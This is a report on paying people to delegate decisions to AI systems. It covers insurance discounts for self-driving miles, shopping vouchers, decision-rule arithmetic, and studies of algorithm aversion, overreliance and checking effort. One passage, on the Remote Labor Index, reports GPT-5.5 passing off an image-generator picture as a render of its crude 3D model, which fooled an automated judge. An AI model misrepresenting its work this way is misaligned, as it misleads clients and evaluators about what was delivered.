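# What happens when users are paid to delegate more decisions to AI systems

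## What it means to pay for delegation, and when delegation goes too far

Payment for delegation is any reward that grows with the amount of decision-making a person hands to an automated system. For example, the US insurer Lemonade sells Tesla owners a car insurance policy with a low base rate plus a few cents for every mile they drive, and it halves the per-mile charge while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system is on. The company tells customers, "The more you drive with FSD, the less you pay." If the ordinary rate were six cents a mile, the charge for a thousand miles would be $60 without FSD and $30 with it, on top of the base rate.

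Lemonade gave lower risk as its reason when it launched the policy in Arizona in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). In October Lemonade (2026) extended the offer to Teslas with older hardware. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is partial driving automation. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over.

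Delegation here means letting a system make or carry out a decision that the person would otherwise make, whether or not the person later checks the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which delegation also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The looser definition suits paid delegation better, because the Tesla driver gives up the steering but keeps the duty to watch. Judging whether such rewards push people too far requires defining "too far", which takes some arithmetic.

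### Forms of payment, and who pays for mistakes

A discount is only one way to pay for delegation. In February 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba offered free drinks and coupons to people who completed a purchase through Qwen, its AI app, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba’s latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce*. Caixin Global (2026) reported more than ten million orders within nine hours. Alibaba Cloud reported over 120 million in six days, in a campaign worth 3 billion yuan ($431 million), so the average subsidy was at most 25 yuan (about $3.60) an order. There was no comparison group without vouchers, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the payment. They also do not measure whether the agent chose well.

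Employers, health payers and trading platforms can reward delegation too. These arrangements differ in who pays, what the payer measures, and who is harmed when the system makes a mistake.

| Form of payment | Who pays | What the payer counts | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount on insurance | Insurer | Automated miles | Driver, other road users, and the insurer through claims |
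| Voucher | Shopping platform | Orders completed through an agent | Mostly the shopper, sometimes the seller |
| Fee per use | Health insurer or public payer | Uses of decision software | Patient, and the clinic if it is liable |
| Workplace rating or bonus | Employer | Tokens (units of text a model processes), sessions | Employer, customers, colleagues who repair the work |
| Lower commission | Marketplace or broker | Sales or trades placed by a system | The seller or trader, on their own account |

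The last column matters most for what follows. External loss is the part of an error's harm that falls on someone other than the person who delegated. A trader who lets a program place orders with her own savings causes almost no external loss. When a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from a program, the patient bears most of the harm.

Insurance is unusual because the payer also covers much of the damage. Lemonade loses money if it gives away more in discounts than it saves in claims, so it has a reason to set the discount accurately (though a young company may also price low to win customers). If the discount matches the fall in claims, it just passes on a saving. Vouchers that a platform hands out to make its app popular don't reflect any reduction in errors, and the platform may not learn how many bad purchases they led to.

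Besides setting prices, sellers can limit how much users delegate. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models an AI provider that gives each product a price and a ceiling on how much of a task the system may take over. Users who gain more from delegating buy products with equal or higher ceilings. In that model, a cheaper product with a low ceiling can restrain delegation, while a price cut alone would encourage it.

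### What a payment can change

Suppose the insured driver would normally use the system on motorways and drive herself in town. Half-price miles may lead her to hand over more driving in total. They may also change which driving she hands over, so that the system handles a crowded street at dusk, where it performs worse than on a motorway. And they may affect her checking, meaning the effort she spends watching the system or reviewing its output to catch errors.

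These effects don't always change together. She could double her automated miles, all of them on motorways, and watch as closely as before, in which case the discount has probably done some good. Or she could keep her mileage the same and start reading messages at the wheel. A count of automated miles, or of orders through Qwen, measures only how much is delegated. To judge the rest, we need to know how well the system does on the tasks that the payment added and whether anyone was monitoring it.

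### The decision rule

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model of how a reward shifts the point at which a person hands a decision over to an AI system. It builds on *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020). In the model, a person receives the system's answer to a task and can either accept it or ignore it and work out her own.

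Write P_AI for the chance that the system is right on this task and P_H for the chance that she would be right. A right answer earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and deciding for herself takes effort worth λ. (Bansal and colleagues fix the reward at 1; Holstein and colleagues let it vary.) Accepting costs no effort. Her expected payoffs are:

Accept: P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β

Decide herself: P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ

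She accepts when the upper line is at least as large as the lower one. Collecting terms gives (γ + β)·P_AI − β ≥ (γ + β)·P_H − β − λ. The two −β terms cancel, and dividing by γ + β leaves:

**P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)**

The sum γ + β is her stake, the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong. If the system is less accurate than she is, accepting its answer loses her, on average, the difference in accuracy times the stake, but saves her λ in effort. She accepts as long as the saving is at least as big as the loss. So even a person who knows exactly how accurate the system is will accept answers from one that is somewhat less accurate than she is. Holstein and colleagues stress this because much earlier research had attributed such behaviour to bias or misplaced trust. In their model, the accuracy gap she will tolerate is small when the stakes are high and disappears only when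 accepting saves no effort.

People seem to respond to these quantities in the expected direction. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had 114 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI and varied how much they earned for a correct answer. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when more money was at stake. The experiment isolates the effect of a payment, but one for accuracy (a larger γ), which is close to the opposite of paying for delegation. Holstein and colleagues likewise found that bonuses for deciding alone made people accept less advice.

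Neither model has a reward for accepting. To represent one, add a payment s that the person collects whenever she accepts, whether or not the answer turns out right. This term is an extension of Holstein and colleagues' rule and does not appear in their paper. It adds s to the payoff from accepting, and the same steps give:

**P_AI ≥ P_H − (λ + s)/(γ + β)**

Paying someone a dollar to delegate therefore makes deciding for themselves less attractive, just as a dollar's worth of extra effort would. Because the stake is in the denominator, a given payment has a large effect on someone with little to lose from an error and hardly any on someone who would lose a great deal.

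### When delegation costs more than it saves

Suppose a person is right 90% of the time, has $100 at stake in each decision, and spends $3 worth of effort on it. Without a payment, she accepts any system that is right at least 0.90 − 3/100 = 87% of the time. A payment of $5 for each task she delegates lowers that minimum to 0.90 − 8/100 = 82%. The same payment would lower it from 75% to 50% if she had only $20 at stake, and by half a percentage point if she had $1,000 at stake.

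The user accepts a system that is right 85% of the time only because of the payment. It makes five more errors per hundred tasks than she would, which costs her an average of $5 a task. She saves $3 of effort and collects the $5 payment, so she comes out $3 ahead, while the payer loses $5. Together they lose $2 a task, because the payment only moves money between them and the extra errors cost $2 more than the effort she saves.

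Over-delegation means handing over a decision when the expected harm from the AI system's extra errors, to everyone affected, outweighs the effort saved. Under-delegation is the opposite mistake of keeping a decision when the effort saved by handing it over would outweigh that harm.

Now suppose each error also costs other people $200. The total cost of an error is then $300, and delegation breaks even at an accuracy of 0.90 − 3/300 = 89%. The person counts only her own $100, so she accepts systems down to 87% even without payment, which is already too low. The $5 payment lowers her threshold to 82%, which widens the range of systems she accepts but shouldn't from two percentage points to seven. With the 85% system, the combined loss is now $12 per task, because the extra errors cost $15 and the saved effort is worth $3.

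A negative reward would bring her to the right limit. If she had to pay $2 for each task she delegated, she would accept only systems that were right at least 0.90 − (3 − 2)/100 = 89% of the time. The $2 is what her delegation costs other people at that limit, since a system at 89% makes one more error per hundred tasks than she does and each error costs them $200. Holding her liable for the $200 would work equally well, as it would raise β and leave the choice to her. A model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) includes a similar penalty on detected AI-generated output, which also reduces reliance on the AI. This arithmetic uses assumed numbers. Real losses to other people are hard to estimate, and a charge set too high would lead people to delegate too little.

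A payment also changes behavior only on the tasks the system does worst. Suppose a system is right on 98% of routine tasks and 84% of awkward ones. The person above delegates the routine tasks without being paid. If she is offered $5 for each task she delegates, she collects it for the routine tasks she would have delegated anyway and starts delegating the awkward ones, which the system does badly. The system's average accuracy across an even mix is 91%, better than her own 90%, so a manager who looked only at the average would think the system was worth paying people to use.

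#### Why accuracy alone is the wrong test

Researchers use several standards for overreliance, which give different results in ordinary cases. Vasconcelos and colleagues count overreliance whenever a person accepts an answer that turns out to be wrong. This is easy to measure in a laboratory, but by this count even someone who sensibly accepts answers from a system that is right 99% of the time will sometimes overrely. Holstein and colleagues judge by the odds beforehand, and count overreliance when a person follows a system that is less likely to be right than she is.

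The accuracy test ignores effort. Suppose the system is right 89% of the time, in the version of the example where nobody else gets hurt. By deciding for herself, the person avoids one error per hundred tasks, which is worth $1 a task, but the effort costs her $3 a task. Under the accuracy test, she should still decide for herself. Holstein and colleagues calculate the bonus for correct independent answers that would get her to do so as λ/P_H, the cost of her effort divided by her accuracy, which is $3.33 here. An employer who paid it would be getting $1 of benefit from $3 of work. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that in low-stakes work people may reasonably trade a little accuracy for less mental effort.

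Economic models of the workplace have a related problem, because they often judge delegation from the organisation's point of view. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows that workers delegate more than their employer would like, because delegating saves the worker effort while the organisation is exposed to the errors. But the employer in the model gives no weight to the worker's effort, so some of what Gans calls over-delegation would not be excessive if that effort were counted.

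The same caution applies to *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), which describes "rational over-delegation" by workers who have less at stake than their institution. In its illustrative setting, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. When the worker delegates a task without checking the result, she loses 1.4 on average from the extra errors, so she does it whenever the task would take more effort than that. The institution loses 2.6 on average. It counts only 30% of her effort, which is at most 5, so the effort she saves is worth at most 1.5 to the institution, and it never gains from unchecked delegation. This conflict of interest exists even if no one misjudges the AI. But a full accounting would weigh all of her effort against everyone's losses,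 and the resulting limit on delegation need not match the institution's.

Data from a clinician reading chest X-rays show how the accuracy test and the cost test can give different results. Huang and colleagues fitted their model to the clinician's readings of 38 cases from a larger dataset, counting a case as correct only if all 14 possible findings matched the experts' labels. The clinician got 44.7% of cases right alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, but took about a third less time with it. The AI alone got 36.8%. Nobody was paid to use the AI, so this is evidence about use, not about payment. Because accuracy fell, the arrangement fails the accuracy test. The cost test weighs the harm to patients from about five extra mistakes per hundred cases against the value of the time saved. The arrangement probably fails that test too for X-rays, but the same trade-off would pass it for sorting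 holiday photographs.

This report therefore uses the cost-based definition of over-delegation throughout. Applying this definition requires more information than the accuracy test does, and some of the evidence lacks that information.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the person knows how accurate the system is. If she does, and accepting takes no effort, she never delegates too little, because even without a payment she accepts any system at least as good as she is. A payment can therefore help only when something outside the rule holds her back, such as a wrong belief, the effort of learning a new tool, or fear of blame.

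Suppose a system is right 92% of the time, but a worker believes it is right only 85% of the time. She keeps the task, wasting $3 of effort and $2 in avoidable errors each time. A $5 payment lowers the accuracy she requires before delegating to 82%, so she correctly hands the task over. Her colleague believes a different system is right 85% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time, and also delegates for $5. The payment doesn't distinguish between people who underrate a system and people who overrate it, because both respond to it. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much, and their work gets worse in more cases. Workers who underestimate it do more by hand, missing gains and avoiding losses.

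The rule depends on accuracy on the task at hand, so published accuracy figures are not enough to apply it. Gans compares a system's knowledge to a bridge with unevenly spaced pylons. If spans of two metres alternate with spans of eight, the average span is five metres. But a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. In the basic version of the model, the average error users encounter is twice what a benchmark would show if it weighted every gap equally. An organisation that pays staff to use a system because of such a benchmark may be paying for delegation that they have good reason to avoid.

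The rule also leaves out checking. It assumes the person either accepts an answer blind or ignores it, but people often look an answer over and redo the task if it seems wrong. A quick check can make a system worth using even when its answers aren't worth accepting blind. Consider the 85% system again, which wasn't worth accepting without a payment. Suppose that for $1 of effort the person can catch half its errors, that she redoes those tasks with her usual 90% success, and that she raises no false alarms. Overall accuracy rises to nearly 92%, at a cost of about $1.20 a task, and she comes out about $3.50 a task ahead of doing the work herself.

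The cost of checking work depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues contrast work that a machine can verify, such as a mathematical proof, with open-ended research that needs expensive human oversight. They also separate actions that people can undo, like drafting an email, from those they cannot, like sending it. A check on an irreversible action helps only if it happens beforehand. Gans adds that an organisation gains from compulsory checks when they cost less than accepting the bad work they would catch. The gain is largest for systems that are almost good enough, since very good systems need little checking and very bad ones should not be given the work.

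In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker does the task by hand, delegates it unchecked, or delegates it and checks the result. Small differences in how well she can spot errors can abruptly change which she chooses. Though they do not draw this out, their model implies that a flat reward for each delegated task, paid whether or not the worker checks, gives a worker who already delegates no reason to check less, because it does not change the benefit of another minute of checking. But the reward does bring in workers who used to do the task by hand, and those who are poor at spotting errors will delegate it unchecked.

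That result depends on the payment being flat. If the worker loses the reward when she overrides the system, she gains less by catching an error. In the running example, catching one is worth $87 to her without a payment ($90 of expected benefit minus $3 to redo the task) and $82 if she gives up a $5 reward by stepping in. A reward per task can also make checking more expensive when hours are limited, because the worker could use that time to earn the reward on the next task. The insured Tesla driver forfeits a few cents for every mile she drives after taking over, which is small compared with the cost of a crash. An employee whose rating depends on how many tasks she passes to an AI may lose much more by slowing down to read its output.

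## The case for paying people to delegate

The case for rewards is that people often delegate too little without them. They turn down systems that would make better decisions than they do, and a reward offsets their reluctance. In insurance, the simpler argument is that customers should pay lower premiums if they use a system that causes fewer accidents.

### People abandon algorithms that make mistakes

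The best-known evidence that people delegate too little comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Across five studies, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even though it made smaller errors than they did.

In the first study, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. They received eight facts about each of a series of real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast each person's percentile rank among classmates. They also learned that analysts had built a model to make the same forecasts from the same data. The researchers randomly split them into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and the last had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their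 own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants, which paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true rank.

The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. *An example data analysis* reanalyzes the study's data and reports how many participants in each group chose the model.

| What participants saw beforehand | Chose the model |
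|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model do better. In two further studies, the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, and people made nearly twice the model's error. Seeing the model perform still made people less willing to choose it, though the effect was weaker. In the smaller of these two studies, the drop among people who had seen the model do better could have been due to chance. Participants who chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts reacted the same way, so pride in one's own work can't be the whole explanation.

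In the admissions study, watching the model lowered people's confidence in it by only about half a point on a five-point scale. But most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so a small loss of confidence was enough to change many decisions.

In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) called the problem "a major challenge for any organization interested in making accurate forecasts". That concern could easily lead to paying people to stay with the better forecaster. The researchers instead tested letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts slightly, which made them more willing to use it.

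The original studies didn't pay anyone for choosing the model, so they measure what people do with automation without that incentive. One study varied how accurate people had to be to earn money. Those who had to come within 20 percentiles chose the model less often than those who had to come within five, apparently because the easier target made them more confident in themselves.

Delegating saves effort in most jobs, but it saved none in the admissions study, because participants made all ten forecasts whichever option they chose. An employee who can go home earlier by accepting the system's answer has more reason to accept it, so the study probably overstates how often such an employee would refuse.

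### When people prefer the algorithm

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then revise the guess after receiving advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound off his actual weight. People who thought it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it on average, while those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. Participants also gave more weight to algorithmic advice when predicting song rankings and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result on attraction, and the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

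Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task without showing anyone the model's track record. They found that 88% of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another person's, and 66% preferred it to their own. This is compatible with algorithm aversion, because the earlier studies also found that people were generally willing to use a model they had not seen perform, and that seeing its errors put them off.

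People may also like an algorithm's advice and still use too little of it. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm averaged the guesses of 314 people, so anyone who wanted to be accurate should have adopted its answer. Participants moved their own estimates about a third of the way toward it. Seventy US national security professionals largely ignored advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who received it. If it is worth paying anyone to delegate, experienced staff who discount good advice look like the best candidates.

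General reluctance to use AI seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled experiments on 76,142 consumers over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years.

The remaining reluctance depends on the task. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a review of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't want personal treatment. They resist it for skin cancer diagnosis even though it has proved at least as good as people. Someone who wants a doctor to look at a mole may know how accurate the software is, in which case a payment could compensate her for giving up the doctor but would not correct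 a mistake.

Greater trust in AI doesn't necessarily change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT rated their adviser far more trustworthy than those who discussed it with another person did, but donations did not differ significantly between these two groups, or between either group and people who had no adviser. A donation has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone relied on AI too little. It does suggest that surveys of trust are weak evidence about delegation.

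### Beliefs lag behind the systems

Even a person who judged an AI system fairly when she tried it may be wrong about it a few months later. The Remote Labor Index gives an idea of how fast AI systems change. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built this test from real freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

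The newsletter Import AI (2026) put the best score at 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. By November it was 41.3%, the score Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for the company's new model.

HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) quoted Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index at Scale AI, as saying "I wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump" when the top score was 4.17%. A manager who read the interview and decided against using AI agents had good grounds at the time, but by November the best score was ten times higher.

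Some of the rise came from changes in how the testers ran the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes better agent software, generous budgets and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. A customer with a simpler set-up would see a smaller improvement.

More importantly, a score of 41.3% means the AI's work still fell short of the professional's on almost six projects in ten. A client therefore has good reason not to hand over a whole project sight unseen, even if her other beliefs about AI are outdated. The projects are also more self-contained than most jobs, and Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such tasks therefore don't imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

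People can overestimate an AI system as well as underestimate it. On one architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture should have shown its 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the model itself was crude. An automated judge tested by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. A client who looks only at the picture could also overrate the work, and paying her to delegate would make that mistake worse.

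People appear to revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. As they watched it succeed or fail, they changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. They delegated more when their estimates were higher.

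Biswas and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy on each task fixed, so they did not observe people tracking a system that improves. Still, if someone revises her estimate of a system's accuracy only half as much as the evidence warrants, her estimate will lag behind as the system improves. She will also be slow to notice that a system is bad at something, so a payment justified by people's slowness to notice improvements would also go to people who are slow to notice weaknesses.

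### The cost of going first

Suppose learning to use a system well takes time worth $200. For the person in the earlier examples, who is right 90% of the time, a system that is right 92% of the time saves $5 a task in effort and errors. She needs 40 tasks to recover the $200. If she expects only 30, she would gain $150, so she doesn't learn to use it, which is the right choice if only her own interests count.

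But her experience may be useful to others. She learns which instructions work and which tasks not to give the system. Suppose this saves two colleagues $50 each when they start. The group would then gain $250 for an outlay of $200, but she would still have no reason to go first. A one-off payment of just over $50 would change her mind and leave everyone better off, even after counting the cost of the payment.

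This is the standard economic argument for subsidising something whose benefits spill over to other people. It supports a reward only if others benefit from what she learns, because otherwise she already has enough reason to put in the time when it is worthwhile. The reward should also end once she has learned. After that, the $5 saving is enough to keep her delegating, and further payments would mainly lead her to delegate the tasks that the system handles worst as well.

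A user who tries a system on a new task and rejects it deserves the same reward as one who adopts it, because finding out that the system is very bad at the task saves her colleagues from trying it themselves. A bonus for each delegated task pays her almost nothing for that discovery.

The size of these spillovers is unknown, and none of the experiments above measures it. Rapid improvement in AI systems reduces them, because advice about what a system can't do may be wrong within months. It also matters who pays, because an employer benefits from its subsidy when its staff teach each other, while a shopping platform that hands out vouchers, as Alibaba did, may mostly be paying to shape its customers' habits.

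### When a discount passes on a real saving

A reward for delegation can be justified even if everyone knows exactly how accurate the system is. Suppose each error costs the user $100 and other people $200, and an insurer covers the $200. The 92% system makes two fewer errors per hundred tasks than she does, which saves the insurer $4 a task, but she receives none of that saving if she pays a flat premium.

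Now suppose she dislikes using the system, so that delegating a task costs her $5 in extra effort instead of saving her $3. She still gains $2 from avoiding her own errors, but that is less than $5, so she refuses. But delegation also saves the insurer $4, so the two of them together would gain $1 a task. If the insurer passes on the whole $4 as a discount, she comes out $1 ahead and accepts, and the insurer loses nothing.

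The right payment in this case is the difference in accuracy times the harm to others:

**s = (P_AI − P_H) × external loss**

For the 92% system, this gives 0.02 × $200 = $4. For a system that is right 89% of the time, it gives −$2, which is the same $2 charge that brought the user to the correct limit in the earlier example. So the argument justifies a discount equal to the harm the system prevents, and a surcharge if the system does more harm than the user would.

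Lemonade gives a reason of this form for charging Tesla drivers less for automated miles. It is the strongest argument for payment because it doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken. But the argument holds only if the formula uses the system's accuracy on the tasks people delegate because of the discount, and an insurer that calculates accuracy from the miles people already automate may get it wrong.

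### What a $7 payment buys

The arguments from algorithm aversion and outdated beliefs both treat a payment as a correction for distrust, and the decision rule shows how large the correction has to be. Return to the user who saves $3 of effort by delegating. The system is right 92% of the time, but she believes it is right only 80% of the time. She accepts it if

0.80 ≥ 0.90 − (3 + s)/100

which means that s must be at least $7. With that payment she delegates, and the change is worth $5 a task to her and the payer together.

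Her neighbour has the same skill and the same stake, and he also believes that his system, a different one, gets 80% of tasks correct. He is right. He too accepts the $7 to delegate, and he makes ten more errors per hundred tasks than he would by himself. Those errors cost $10 a task and delegating saves $3 of effort, so he and the payer together lose $7 a task.

Whoever offers the $7 can't tell these two people apart, because they have the same doubts and would take the same payment to set them aside. If everyone who holds out is like one of these two, the payment does more good than harm only when more than seven in twelve of them (58%) are wrong to doubt the system. If each error also costs other people $200, accepting the 92% system is worth $9 a task and accepting the 80% system loses $27, so at least three-quarters of the doubters would have to be wrong. Evidence that people on average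 underrate AI doesn't show that either threshold is met for a particular task.

Accurate information would lead the two people to different choices. She would accept the 92% system without payment, since it is well above the 87% she requires, and he would still refuse. The payer would keep the $7, and nobody would adopt a system that makes things worse.

A trial could supply that information if it is long enough. Over 20 tasks, the better system makes 1.6 errors on average and the worse one makes 4. A user who adopts a system if it makes two errors or fewer will reject the better one about a fifth of the time and accept the worse one about as often. With 50 tasks and a limit of six errors, each mistake happens about a tenth of the time. The user can do the tasks herself alongside the system, which saves no effort during the trial but exposes nobody to the system's errors.

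The experiments give reasons to doubt that people would use a trial this way. In the admissions study, 15 forecasts with feedback served as a trial, and they made people less willing to use the better forecaster. People also apply what they learn about an AI on one task to other tasks. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 611 people to predict how much water two imaginary crops needed, one by a simple rule and the other with little guidance. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people delegated fewer predictions about the easier crop to it, even though its predictions for that crop were the best possible.

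So a trial probably needs a scorecard that compares the system's errors with the user's own for each kind of task. An employer could pay staff to complete the comparison, whether or not they then choose to delegate. That would compensate them for being the first to try the system, without paying them an extra $7 to delegate to one that is right only 80% of the time.

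## The case that payment pushes delegation too far

The opposing view is that the harm from paying people to delegate goes beyond persuading a few who were right to refuse. Payment can also lead people to put less effort into checking, expose them to systems that make them careless, and lead them to ignore harm to others. It may also encourage false beliefs about what a system can do, or make cheating easier. Most of the evidence comes from theory or from experiments in which nobody was paid for delegating, so it is more useful for understanding the effects of delegation than the effects of payment.

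### Effort follows the reward

An employer can easily count how often staff use an AI system, but can rarely tell how carefully they read its output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They showed that when a job has several parts and pay rewards only the parts that are easy to measure, workers shift their effort to those parts. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect creative thinking and writing to drill whatever the tests covered. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina went beyond drilling and gave students the answers.

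A simplified version of the model shows why this happens. Suppose a worker spends t₁ minutes delegating tasks and t₂ minutes checking the results. Her employer pays her α for each minute of delegating and nothing for checking, and the cost of her effort, C, depends only on the total time. On top of her salary, she gets:

α·t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

If she moves a minute from checking to delegating, her effort stays the same and she earns α more. If she cares only about money and effort, she stops checking altogether, however small α is. If α is zero, she loses nothing by dividing her time the way her employer asks. This is why Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed salary can work better than a bonus, even when the employer has a good measure of output. (Their full model adds measurement error and a worker who dislikes risk.)

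Paying a user for each task she delegates also draws time away from checking when her hours are limited. Suppose she takes four minutes to hand over a task and six to check the result, and she gets $1 per task. In five hours she can delegate 75 tasks without checking any and earn $75, or delegate and check 30 tasks and earn $30.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the worker gains nothing from checking. Most workers care at least a little whether the output is right, if only because they may have to fix it later. Such a worker keeps checking until another minute of it is worth less to her than the reward she could earn in that minute, so a small reward may reduce checking only slightly. She could also spend some of the time that delegation saves on checking. We can't estimate the size of the effect for AI from the model, though companies that rank staff by token use come close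 to the situation it describes.

### Good systems can make people less careful

People may also check a system's work less because the system is good. If so, paying them to use it more would give them more opportunities to miss its errors. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and chose which candidates to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua could compare each decision with the candidate's score.

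He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or always, and told them how accurate theirs was. They reviewed four applications alone and eight for practice with whatever help their group received, learning after each one whether they had been right. The remaining 32 applications counted towards the results. Besides their hourly rate, which averaged about $40, recruiters earned up to $20 for accuracy.

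| AI's accuracy | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Score out of ten | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Each AI group's figure is the average without AI plus that group's estimated difference from it. The figures exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The score out of ten combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

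Recruiters with the 75% system spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% system and did slightly better. But the gap in correct decisions was only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The gap in the score out of ten was on the border of statistical significance, and the two groups did not clearly differ in how many sections of each application they opened. The 85% system barely changed how long recruiters spent compared with having no AI. It is therefore more accurate to say the weaker AI made recruiters work harder than to say the better one made them careless.

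Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which effort is worthwhile only if the AI's advice is uncertain enough. Suppose a correct decision is worth ten times the effort of reading an application carefully. The recruiter then reads carefully only when the AI's advice has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A more accurate AI gives her fewer such cases, so she more often accepts a small risk of error instead of checking. If careful reading always gives the right answer, as the model assumes, people who distrust the AI make better decisions. The studies of algorithm aversion suggest the opposite.

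The recruiter in this model skips the reading only when it would be a greater burden to her than the errors it would prevent. Skipping it is over-delegation only if her errors also hurt someone else, such as the company or the applicants.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have made 85% of decisions correctly on its own, compared with 74% for the recruiters who used it. The recruiters would have done better by always following its advice, so they delegated too little on this task. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the instructions praised the better AI more, which makes it hard to know what people were responding to. He is more optimistic about the finding on time. Whatever the size of the effect, it comes from the quality of the AI, since Dell'Acqua didn't pay anyone for following its advice.

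No direct replication with recruiters seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest test is a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky. Participants judged whether statements were true, and some saw an AI's estimate of the probability. They made less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly worsened their own judgement, and more precise information from the AI still helped them overall. When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the others to people.

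Checking less can be sensible, too. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a qualitative study, said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Another admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. A reward for each delegated task gives people a reason to rush, although the study did not test this.

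An employer could pay for checking as well, but that gets more expensive as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. For example, suppose a check takes $1 of effort and always finds any error. An employer who pays for each error found must offer at least $6.67 if 15% of outputs are wrong, but $100 if only 1% are.

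In *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (2026), Fahn, Li and Sun describe a related problem. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. In their model, careful work always succeeds and passable work succeeds with probability q. An employer who sees only the result, and cannot fine the worker for failing, must pay at least this much for a success to make careful work worthwhile:

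(cost of careful work − cost of passable work) / (1 − q)

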